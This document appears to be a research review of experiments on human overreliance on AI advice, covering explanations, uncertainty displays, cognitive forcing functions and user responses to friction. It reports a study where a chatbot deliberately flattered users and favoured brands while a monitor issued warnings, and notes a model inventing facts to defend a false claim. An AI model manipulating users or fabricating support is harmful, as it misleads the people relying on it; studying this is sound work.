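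People who saw explanations for both sides of a claim usually chose the side that seemed stronger, which worked when the model could not make a good case for the false side. In 26.9% of the participants' comments, both explanations had reached the same conclusion, even though the researchers had asked for opposite ones. In other cases, the model made up facts to support the false side. One explanation defended a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins by stating that he ranked third, while the opposing explanation correctly ranked him fifth. The two were equally fluent, so someone who did not know the ranking could not tell from the text which was right.

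#### Evidence with and without an explanation

Si and colleagues concluded that adding explanations to the passages brought no benefit. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the pattern is similar to the one in Kim and colleagues' much larger study. The table shows how adding an explanation to evidence changed people's accuracy in each study.

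| Change in accuracy from adding an explanation to evidence | Si and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI was right | +8 points | +6.5 points |
| Where the AI was wrong | −11 points | −8.7 points |

Evidence thus seems to protect people less when they also get an explanation, perhaps because the explanation makes the evidence seem unnecessary. Si and colleagues used a much older model, whose contradictions and invented facts may be less typical of current systems, but Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with text from a newer model.

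### Explaining the AI's uncertainty

Most explanations argue for the AI's answer. An alternative is to explain why the AI is unsure, for instance by pointing out that two sources disagree. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment that also forms part of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims. Each claim came with a verdict from the language model Qwen2.5-14B, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could click to open. The documents did not name their sources.

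One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the certainty score, and a third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the score. To explain the score, the software first found the agreeing or conflicting phrases in the claim and the documents that most influenced the model's certainty. It then had the model describe how each agreement or conflict raised or lowered the score. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

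| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Overreliance was lowest in the group that read about uncertainty, as expected, but the differences in how the groups used the verdicts were small and not significant. Explanations of uncertainty appear to have made people slightly more cautious about right and wrong verdicts alike. Some participants found these explanations confusing. One explanation concerned a claim that a windmill could never produce as much energy as it took to build. It listed one conflict that raised the model's certainty and two matching phrases that lowered it, and left the reader to weigh them.

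These explanations also had little chance to succeed because the researchers balanced the claims so that the AI was highly certain as often when it was wrong as when it was right. People used its verdict more often when its certainty was high (62.6% against 46.5%), which would make sense with a calibrated system but could not help them here. A fairer test would use a model that is at least somewhat more certain when it is right.

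The two kinds of explanation had a clearer effect on how people used the evidence. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with just over half of those with one. Opening fewer documents did not lead people to accept measurably more wrong verdicts, perhaps because one document was often enough to tell whether a verdict was right. Some people also compared the explanation with the documents and took a mismatch as a sign of error. People most often reported basing their decisions on the evidence, in 67.8% of cases.

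All but three of Warren and colleagues' 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked on a link. The documents were on the same page as the answer, which may explain much of the difference. Participants also had a specific reason to read them, because their task was to decide whether a verdict was ready for release. They could ask for more research without penalty, so their low acceptance of wrong verdicts does not show what people would do if they needed an answer at once.

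### Displayed reasoning steps

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some products show users this text or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that showing reasoning steps made people more likely to accept answers, whether or not they were correct. Explanations that the model wrote after answering had the same effect, although a series of steps might seem easier to check than a finished argument, because one bad step is enough to cast doubt on the conclusion. Different groups saw different kinds of explanation, and participants had no way to verify the solution.

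Because of the last condition, the result applies to people who ask a chatbot questions beyond their own knowledge and have no other source at hand. They cannot check any step, so they can judge the reasoning only by how convincing it sounds. The result may not hold for users who can redo a sum or run a piece of code.

Whether a reader can catch a mistake in the steps also depends on its type. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which varied whether the displayed reasoning was correct and how confident it sounded, distinguishes reasoning that is incomplete, inconsistent or invented. A careful reader can find an inconsistency without looking anything up, but needs to understand the problem to notice a missing step, and needs outside evidence to recognise an invented fact. This fits the fact-checking experiment, where people caught more errors through contradictions than in any other way, and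 the false ranking for Joe Torre misled some of them.

Displayed steps have two further drawbacks. They take longer to read than a short explanation, which slows checking, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted longer explanations more without getting better at spotting errors. People may also mistake the steps for a record of how the model reached its answer. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, four people got this impression from the step-by-step form itself. But the written steps may not match the model's internal computation, so even a careful reader who finds nothing wrong with them has not checked the process that produced the answer.

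### Which explanations can expose an error

An explanation can expose a wrong answer only if the error shows up in the explanation. The drawn path always showed the error, because any path to a wrong exit had to cross a wall. Highlighting phrases in beer reviews was less reliable, since a review can contain praise and still be negative. Language models contradict themselves in some of their wrong answers, but most wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment came with a consistent explanation that made them more convincing.

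Finding that mark must also take the reader less work than answering the question on their own. The written maze directions did not meet this requirement, and contradictions in long answers may not meet it either. Finally, the reader needs something to compare the explanation with, such as the maze itself, a source document or their own knowledge. Without that, they can notice only contradictions within the explanation.

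An explanation can help users judge an answer even if it isn't faithful to how the AI reached that answer. In the maze experiments, the path helped people because they could check it against the maze, even though the researchers had drawn it and no AI had followed it. Conversely, a faithful explanation of why a model gave a false date might only be that the date appeared on many web pages, which sounds like a good reason to believe the date. Faithful explanations are useful for other purposes, such as finding out that a model has learned a spurious pattern, but a user who wants to know whether one answer is right needs reasons they can check.

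Kim and colleagues suggest making some errors easier to see with software that detects and highlights contradictions in an explanation. A system that finds a contradiction could often correct or withhold the answer instead, so highlighting would be most useful when the software can detect that two statements conflict but not which one is wrong. Contradictions will also become a less useful clue if newer models explain their remaining errors more consistently. Bansal and colleagues propose explanations that inform users instead of persuading them, for example by presenting the AI's doubts even when it agrees with the user. Another approach is a partial explanation, which gives users relevant facts but leaves them to draw the conclusion.

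## Making users think before they accept an answer

An explanation that exposes an error helps only the users who examine it, and many do not. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to address this by changing what users have to do when they make a decision, rather than by adding information beside the answer. For example, an interface might withhold the answer until the user has tried the question.

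### Origins in medicine

Doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often know enough to make the right one, but a bias misleads them or they put the facts together badly. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes cognitive bias as an important source of diagnostic error that is hard to understand and teach. In 2003, the emergency physician Pat Croskerry wrote about "cognitive forcing strategies" to counter such errors.

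*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) contrasts two ways to reduce bias in doctors' diagnoses. Education uses courses and simulations to teach doctors about common biases in advance, and relies on them to remember the lesson later. Forcing functions take effect while the doctor is making the decision. Examples include a checklist that makes the doctor consider possibilities they would have skipped on first impression, a planned pause before settling on a diagnosis (a diagnostic time-out), and a requirement to rule out a particular alternative explicitly. Studies the paper cites found that forcing functions improved diagnostic accuracy more than education did.

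A doctor in a time-out reconsiders their own first impression and has years of training to draw on. When the method is applied to AI, the user instead reconsiders the AI's answer, often on a subject they asked about because they knew little about it.

### The main forms

| Form | What the user does | What it is meant to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise | Adopting the AI's answer before forming a view |
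| Wait | Looks at the problem during a delay before the AI's answer appears | Accepting an answer before thinking about the question |
| Ask for the answer | Clicks a button to see the AI's answer | Using advice only because it is on the screen |
| Complete a partial explanation | Works out the part of the reasoning that is missing | Treating the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence |
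| Question a plan | Names an assumption behind a step, or says what would happen if the step failed | Approving a plausible plan as a whole |

Some interfaces ask users to answer before they see the AI's answer, a design researchers also use to measure reliance. This works against *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and may also make users curious about why the AI disagrees with them. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding alone. But Schoeffer and colleagues' reanalysis found lower final accuracy among people who answered first.

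A delay is supposed to work in a similar way without requiring an answer. The user forms a guess while waiting, then checks whether the AI's explanation supports it. The button lets users ask for the AI's advice, because unsolicited advice that contradicts someone's first idea can make them resist it and rely on the AI too little. People may also read an explanation more attentively if they asked for it.

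Related designs exist outside decision aids. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites computer security research in which warnings that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. It also cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people who saw an AI's assessment phrased as a question reasoned more accurately than people who received an ordinary explanation or no feedback.

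### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three forms with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time for the first choice and about 1% of the time for both.

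A simulated AI gave the right advice on 75% of the questions. On the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the ingredient with the second-most carbohydrate, which already contained little. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and its top four replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. An attentive participant could catch the error by noticing, for example, that the rice on the plate was missing from the list.

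The experiment had six conditions:

- no AI;
- the suggestion and explanation shown at once;
- the same, with the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was unsure;
- a button that revealed the suggestion and explanation;
- a decision without help, followed by the suggestion, the explanation and a chance to revise;
- a message saying that the AI was processing the image, which stayed up for 30 seconds before the suggestion and explanation appeared.

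Buçinca and colleagues treated the second and third conditions as plain explanations and the last three as cognitive forcing. Each participant answered 13 questions under one design and 13 under another. The first question in each set was practice, and three of the other twelve came with a wrong suggestion.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong: main carbohydrate source** | | | |
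| Correct | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made another mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| **AI wrong: full decision** | | | |
| Correct | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI | – | 30% | 26% |
| Made another mistake | – | 68% | 65% |
| **All questions** | | | |
| Main source correct | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Full decision correct | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong about the main source of carbohydrate, cognitive forcing cut overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers. But almost half of the participants still followed the wrong suggestion. With plain explanations, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 points compared with having no AI, and forcing recovered only 19 of those points.

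When people also had to choose the best replacement, the forcing designs significantly raised the share of correct answers. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this change was not significant. Most errors on this full decision were people's own, since few could find the best replacement without help.

The three forcing designs (a delay, a button and an answer-first step) did not differ significantly from one another. On average, only about 44 people tried each AI design, and each of them saw three wrong suggestions with it, so the experiment could have missed sizeable differences. It therefore gives no basis for choosing among the three. All three also showed an explanation, so these results don't show whether forcing would work without one.

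#### Why overall accuracy did not rise

Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions. If 75% of the questions came with right advice, the published averages imply that people found the main source on about 72% of those questions with plain explanations, 67% with forcing and 40% without AI. Forcing thus seems to have raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If these effects stayed the same, forcing would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time.

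Forcing seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, although this is a rough reconstruction from averages. If it had only made them ignore the AI more, they would have had to fall back on their unaided judgement in almost half of the cases to get from 8% to 27%. Unaided, they were much worse than the AI on the other questions, so their overall accuracy would have dropped to about 50%, but it was 57%.

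The gain was still small for the time it took. If the 30-second delay worked as well as the average forcing design, users answering 100 questions would wait 50 minutes and get about one more answer right.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where software predicts it will improve the decision. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks 24 as doubtful, 12 of them wrong. If forcing had the same effects as in the meal experiment, applying it to all 100 answers would prevent about four wrong decisions and cause about four. Applying it only to the doubtful answers would prevent two or three and cause fewer than one, with a quarter of the delay. Buçinca and colleagues did not test such a system, and it would miss errors in answers the AI had not marked as doubtful.

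#### What participants thought of the designs

Participants rated their agreement with four statements after using each design.

| Average agreement (out of 5) | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

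Forcing designs and plain explanations differed significantly only in how complex people rated them. People wanted to use the forcing designs about as much as the plain explanations, and significantly more than they wanted to work without AI. They also found the task no harder with the forcing designs.

The experiment is best known for a trade-off in which the designs that reduced overreliance most received the worst ratings, but the evidence for this is a set of correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse, and people who found the task harder tended to be better at finding the main source of carbohydrate. These correlations can arise without any effect of the design. Someone who trusts the AI will follow more of its wrong suggestions whichever interface they use, and someone who notices a conflict between the suggestion and the photograph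 has a harder decision to make. The forcing designs did not differ significantly in results or ratings, so the data do not establish that the most effective one was the least popular.

Later accounts of the experiment often go beyond its data. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the forcing designs. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who tested forcing on AI-written plans, say the earlier experiment required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of its conditions required this. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, count the display of the AI's confidence as a forcing function, although the experiment treated it as one of the plain explanations to compare with forcing.

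#### Need for cognition

Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether cognitive forcing would mainly help people who already enjoyed thinking. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questions, split the participants at the median score, and analysed the two halves separately.

| | High need for cognition: plain | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: plain | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
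| **AI wrong** | | | | |
| Main source correct | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI on main source | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Full decision correct | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6–7% |
| **Ratings (out of 5)** | | | | |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

People with a high need for cognition and people with a low one both became significantly better at finding the main source of carbohydrate, but only the high group significantly reduced its overreliance or improved on the full decision. Buçinca and colleagues therefore conclude that forcing benefits people with a high need for cognition more and could widen the gap between the groups. Later work, including *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, repeats the conclusion in that simple form.

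But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the changes differ. Showing a difference requires a direct comparison, which the paper does not report. Overreliance on the main source fell by 20 points in the high group and 13 in the low group. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that chance could easily explain both this gap and the gap in the full decision.

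People who liked effortful thinking followed the AI's errors more often than people who disliked it. With plain explanations, those who liked it followed wrong suggestions in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for those who disliked it. Even with forcing, the rate among those who liked it was 57%, still above the 50% for the other group without forcing. People who disliked effortful thinking were no more accurate, however, because they made more mistakes of their own.

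The high group rated the forcing designs significantly lower than the plain ones for trust and liking, while the low group's ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a low need for cognition might therefore accept stricter forcing. This would be worth testing, but the same caution applies because they also analysed each group's ratings separately.

### Completing a partial explanation

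A partial explanation leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to supply it. Designers hope that someone who has to finish an argument will notice if it doesn't lead to the suggested answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Participants received an AI suggestion with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

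Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the benefit came mainly from making people work, partial explanations should have reduced overreliance more than full ones. The result fits better with Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, where explanations helped when they made an error easy to find. On a network, for example, a full list of the lengths along the suggested path lets a user add them up and compare the total with another route. If some lengths are missing, the user has to look them up first, and some users will not bother.

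Both tasks suit full explanations unusually well because everything participants needed to check them was on the screen. Leaving out the conclusion or a supporting step might help more on questions where a complete explanation mostly persuades people, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT's paragraphs. De Jong and colleagues recommend testing explanations on tasks of varying difficulty. They also found that people with a high need for cognition performed better and benefited more from the AI's explanations in general, not only the partial ones.

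### Questioning an AI's plan

Some AI systems write a plan before they carry out a long task, so that the user can correct misunderstandings early. But a user can approve a plausible plan as carelessly as any other answer. Ghosh and colleagues tested two forcing functions for plans in a study of 214 people, who reviewed AI work on five writing tasks. One was a short practice task, and the others included analysing app reviews, tidying council meeting minutes and summarising a news article.

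For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans. One had a faulty step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps, and each draft carried over the error from its plan. Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. Depending on their group, they then did one of the following:

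- picked a step and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it, from a list of options or in their own words;
- picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed;
- answered both kinds of question;
- clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, and the researchers offered a bonus for good feedback. They counted a participant as overreliant if the feedback accepted a plan or draft that contained a planted error.

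Overreliance was lowest among people who identified assumptions and highest among those who considered what would happen if a step failed. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the one between identifying assumptions and clicking to proceed. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but its only significant advantage was over the what-if question. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, although it led to worse results.

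A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the comparison with the control group even less certain. As published, its odds ratio is 0.45, meaning that people who identified assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. But in the unadjusted results, they gave the most accurate feedback of any group.

One possible explanation is that the second analysis coded accurate and inaccurate feedback the wrong way round. That analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups. It also makes feedback look more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, where the unadjusted results show it was less accurate, and it links open-minded thinking to worse feedback. If the coding was reversed, the question about assumptions did improve on no forcing, but otherwise it may have done harm. Ghosh and colleagues do not discuss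 the conflict, so the experiment cannot settle whether questioning a plan is better than just reading it.

The control condition was also more demanding than ordinary use. People in it had to answer a question about the plan, rate the work twice and write feedback for a possible bonus, which may already have made them think. Forcing questions might make a larger difference in a product where users would usually just click "approve" once. In the study, the forcing questions didn't measurably increase participants' reported mental effort over the whole task.

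### Showing writers what they have borrowed

A writer who uses an AI's suggestion may adopt its wording or opinions without noticing. Welzel and Vincent measured this with 47 people who wrote two responses to O. Henry's story "After Twenty Years", one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared every response with the suggestion for that task. The responses by people who had not seen the suggestion showed how similar two texts about the same story would be anyway.

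People who saw a suggestion wrote text that was slightly more similar to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, vocabulary overlap averaged 0.108 with a suggestion and 0.093 without one, and the match in positive or negative tone averaged 0.092 with a suggestion and 0.040 without. The effect came mostly from the analytical task, where the AI supplied a complete answer. In the creative task, where it supplied only bullet points, only the match in tone rose significantly. Giving people an outline to develop might therefore leave more of the thinking to them, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

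Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers how similar their draft is to any AI text they consult. Writers paste in the AI text, and bars beside the draft show the similarity, changing as they type. This method is gentler than the others because writers can ignore the bars. It is meant to interrupt copying that writers have stopped noticing.

Four students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One tried to make the bars go down, and another saw a bar jump after pasting some text. But a third concluded from the bars that they "could rely more on it", and a fourth was reassured that their reliance was lower than expected. Evidently, the same display can lead some people to try to rely less on AI and reassure others that their reliance is acceptable.

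The study did not test whether the editor reduces overreliance. It had no comparison group for the editor, and the researchers had checked the suggestions in the main experiment for accuracy, so using them was not a mistake. Similarity is also a poor sign of error, because the similarity bars rise as much when a writer copies a correct sentence as when the writer copies a false one. A writer could also lower the bars by rephrasing a false claim without checking it.

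### Trials in which forcing made no difference

In a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, summarised by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias the recommendations introduced, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition (little inclination towards effortful thinking).

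Bias may be harder to detect than the missing ingredient in the meal experiment. If an AI overestimates the risk for one group of patients, each recommendation can still look reasonable by itself, and a person who pauses over a single case has no other cases to compare it with. The result is a reason not to assume that a method developed in medicine will work for every medical decision.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing in longer conversations. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. For some participants, a separate program monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected such a tactic. One group also had to respond to the warnings in writing.

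| | Followed the manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning when the tactic appeared | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written response | 63.0% |

Only the simple warning reduced compliance significantly. The group that had to respond to the warning did not differ significantly from the simple-warning group or the group with no warning, so the results do not show that forcing a response weakened the warning, but there is no sign that it helped. Two other groups learned about the tactics before the conversation, one with a forcing step and one without, and neither complied significantly less than people who got no warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that repeated interruptions may compete for the user's attention when most of the replies are helpful. However, each group had only about 30 people, and following a manipulative recommendation is not quite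 the same as accepting a wrong answer.

*Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

### What users have to think with

Forcing people to think about an answer doesn't give them the knowledge to judge it. Someone who doesn't know which ingredient contains the most carbohydrate won't work it out by looking at a photograph for 30 seconds. If they reject the AI's suggestion anyway, they will probably replace it with a worse one.

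The meal experiment gives this objection some support. On questions where the AI was wrong, people without AI found the main source of carbohydrate 49% of the time but got the full decision right only 18% of the time. Among people shown the wrong suggestion, forcing raised accuracy to 27% and 9% respectively, recovering between 40% and 50% of the accuracy lost in each case. If this is typical, forcing mainly restores some of the judgement people would have used without the AI, and helps little when they would have done badly anyway. The same limit appeared in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where people who rejected the AI's answer were right less often than the AI would have been.

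Simple arithmetic shows when this matters. Suppose a forcing step makes users replace the AI's answer with their own in one case out of five, without helping them choose the right cases. Then

> change in accuracy = 0.20 × (users' accuracy alone − AI's accuracy)

If users are right 42% of the time and the AI is right 75% of the time, as in the meal experiment, accuracy falls by 6.6 percentage points. Forcing raises accuracy only if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, or if they were already more accurate than the AI. As AI systems improve, fewer users will be more accurate than they are.

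However, users can draw on more than their memory. In the meal experiment, they could compare the photograph with the list of ingredients. People can also recognise some mistakes they couldn't have corrected, such as a missing step in a plan. Like hedges, forcing users to think is more promising when they can then check the answer or decline to act on it. In Liu and colleagues' study, some users just asked the same chatbot again.

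People may also fail to use what they know when an AI gives them advice. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, the AI's advice evidently replaced some right answers that participants would have given on their own. Asking participants to answer before they saw the advice, with "I don't know" as an option, might have preserved some of those right answers and reminded other participants how little they knew. Nobody has tested this, and participants could still give up a right answer after seeing the AI's.

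Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, raises a different doubt in a post on Columbia University's statistics blog. She accepts that making people stop and think may have a large effect compared with other remedies, but warns that such results can hide why people were thoughtless in the first place. She expects the harder problems to involve people who do reason deliberately, but from beliefs that guide them almost automatically. For example, a user convinced that an AI is reliable can spend a 30-second pause thinking of reasons its answer must be right.

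Hullman suggests using the effect of a forcing function as a baseline for judging more elaborate designs, because it estimates how much people gain just by paying attention. For instance, a question about the assumptions behind a plan would have to reduce overreliance more than an equally long pause does before researchers could attribute any benefit to the question itself.

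## How users resist and adapt to added friction

In a typical experiment on friction, people use an unfamiliar interface for an hour or less and earn money for finishing. In everyday use, people meet the same added step repeatedly. Some dislike it but do what it asks, while others complete it without thinking, work around it, or switch to a tool that doesn't have it. A design can reduce overreliance even if users dislike it, but it can fail to if they comply without thinking, avoid the step, or leave. Users' ratings of the design may not reveal these responses.

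### Dislike and mental effort

Users do not always dislike friction. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, participants wanted to use the forcing designs about as much as plain explanations. Users can also dislike a design for reasons that have little to do with effort. Some participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study complained that they could not tell how the system had calculated its uncertainty.

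Still, there is good reason to expect users to resist steps that demand thought. A 2024 meta-analysis by David, Vassena and Bijleveld, summarised in Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect*, covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people. The studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Greater mental effort was strongly associated with greater frustration (β = 0.85).

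*Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that thinking is unpleasant in itself. It points out that theories of intrinsic motivation predict the opposite result for thinking that people start on their own initiative, and it is unclear whether the tasks included any such thinking. In response to a similar point, one of the meta-analysis's authors, quoted by Sliwa, says that people may choose demanding activities such as chess despite the effort, not because of it.

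A compulsory prompt resembles the tasks in the meta-analysis because it imposes effort on someone who came for an answer. A mode that users choose to turn on is closer to the self-initiated thinking that the critique describes. In either case, frustration ratings don't show whether people would stop using the tool.

### Six frictions in chatbot exchanges

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. Each person wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six frictions:

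- *Think Multiplier* required a prompt of at least 20 words and gave a reply about half as long as the prompt.
- *User Echo* asked the user to draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied.
- *Hold Reveal* blurred the reply unless the user held down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0 together.
- *Timer Lockout* hid the reply and showed it for 15 seconds each time the user moved a slider.
- *Less is More* limited each reply to one sentence.
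- *Elenchus* replied only with questions.

The table shows how each condition differed from the ordinary chatbot. People using the ordinary chatbot took 3.15 minutes on average, rated their ownership of the text at 2.00 out of 5, and later recalled 38% of what they had written.

| | Workload (points) | Time (minutes) | Ownership (out of 5) | Recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | +5.7 | +3.4 | +1.9 | +23 |
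| User Echo | +2.1 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.0 | +7 |
| Hold Reveal | +4.6 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.0 | +23 |
| Timer Lockout | +5.7 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.2 | +29 |
| Less is More | +4.6 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.4 | +21 |
| Elenchus | +5.6 | +3.0 | +2.3 | +40 |
| No AI | +3.4 | +1.3 | +2.7 | +50 |

All six frictions significantly increased workload, time and the sense of ownership. But writing with any of them took longer than writing without AI, and all except User Echo also involved a higher workload. For a short opinion piece that needs no research, someone who faced these frictions every day would have good reason to write without the chatbot.

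The rise in ownership may mostly reflect how much of the text people wrote themselves, since ownership was highest without AI. It doesn't show that people judged the chatbot's text any better. Chen and Gero did not measure whether anyone accepted wrong answers, and their topics called for opinions more than facts.

The effects on memory were less consistent. Every friction except User Echo significantly improved recall. In an easier test, participants had to identify which of four sentences they had written. The published rates imply that 15 of the 24 succeeded after using the ordinary chatbot, 23 after Elenchus and all 24 after Less is More. The other frictions did not significantly improve scores. Chen and Gero suggest that User Echo helped memory least because the chatbot still supplied finished prose after people had drafted their own idea. If so, making people think before the chatbot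 answers does not ensure that they read the answer carefully.

#### How participants adapted

Some participants changed how they worked in ways the designers would welcome. Participants using Less is More sent an average of 6.0 prompts, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary chatbot, and often built the paragraph piece by piece. One asked for a thesis statement, then a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. Participants using User Echo often stated their own position and had the chatbot develop it.

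When the reply was hard to keep in view, participants asked for less text. One person using Hold Reveal had the chatbot cut its answer to a paragraph and then to "a couple sentences". Another, using Timer Lockout, gave up on the reply and wrote the paragraph alone. A third said they focused on coping with the loss of information instead of developing ideas.

Other users worked around the friction. Chen and Gero had found that a length requirement alone was easy to bypass, so the Think Multiplier software also rejected prompts that repeated a sentence more than three times. One participant still padded prompts with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back in. After early tests, the researchers had also disabled copying in Timer Lockout so that people could not keep the reply visible by pasting it elsewhere. Outside a laboratory, a user could take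 a screenshot or open a different chatbot.

Thoughtless compliance is harder to detect than a workaround, because a log can look the same whether or not the user was thinking. One participant described using Think Multiplier as writing "things for the sake of writing things". Users' descriptions of their own habits are also unreliable. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants who said they checked a language model's output completely also reported accepting its summaries uncritically.

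Participants complained mostly about effort that brought nothing in return. One objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words", and another called the repeated unlocking "a waste of time". Questions from Elenchus helped people who had not yet formed a view but annoyed one participant who already had an argument and wanted evidence for it. When asked to design their own system, many participants described one that could switch between asking questions and giving direct help.

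### Clarifying questions that people did not mind

Some added steps improve the answer the user gets. Before recommending a smart lock, an assistant might ask whether the customer wants to install it themselves. The question delays the recommendation but makes it fit the customer's wishes.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such questions with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a car or planning a trip. Half received the assistant's recommendation directly. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their choices. For each person, one recommendation met all the requirements and the other two each broke one. Participants could find the error by comparing the recommendation with a list of requirements on the same screen.

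| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

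The questions raised acceptance by 15 points when the recommendation was right and 13 points when it was wrong. They therefore reduced unnecessary rejections but increased overreliance, and people became hardly any better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, since the recommendations now matched people's tastes. People asked for changes based on preference in 11% of cases, down from 19%.

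The errors people missed were mostly in the parts the assistant had asked about. For example, after saying they would install the lock themselves, participants might see a suitable lock that would arrive in two weeks when they needed it within one. They accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error concerned something the assistant had not asked about. The group that answered no questions accepted a similar share, 39%.

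Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, but their experiment could not distinguish between them. After answering a question about part of the task, people may feel that the assistant has dealt with it, or a paragraph that reflects their own choice may look more carefully considered.

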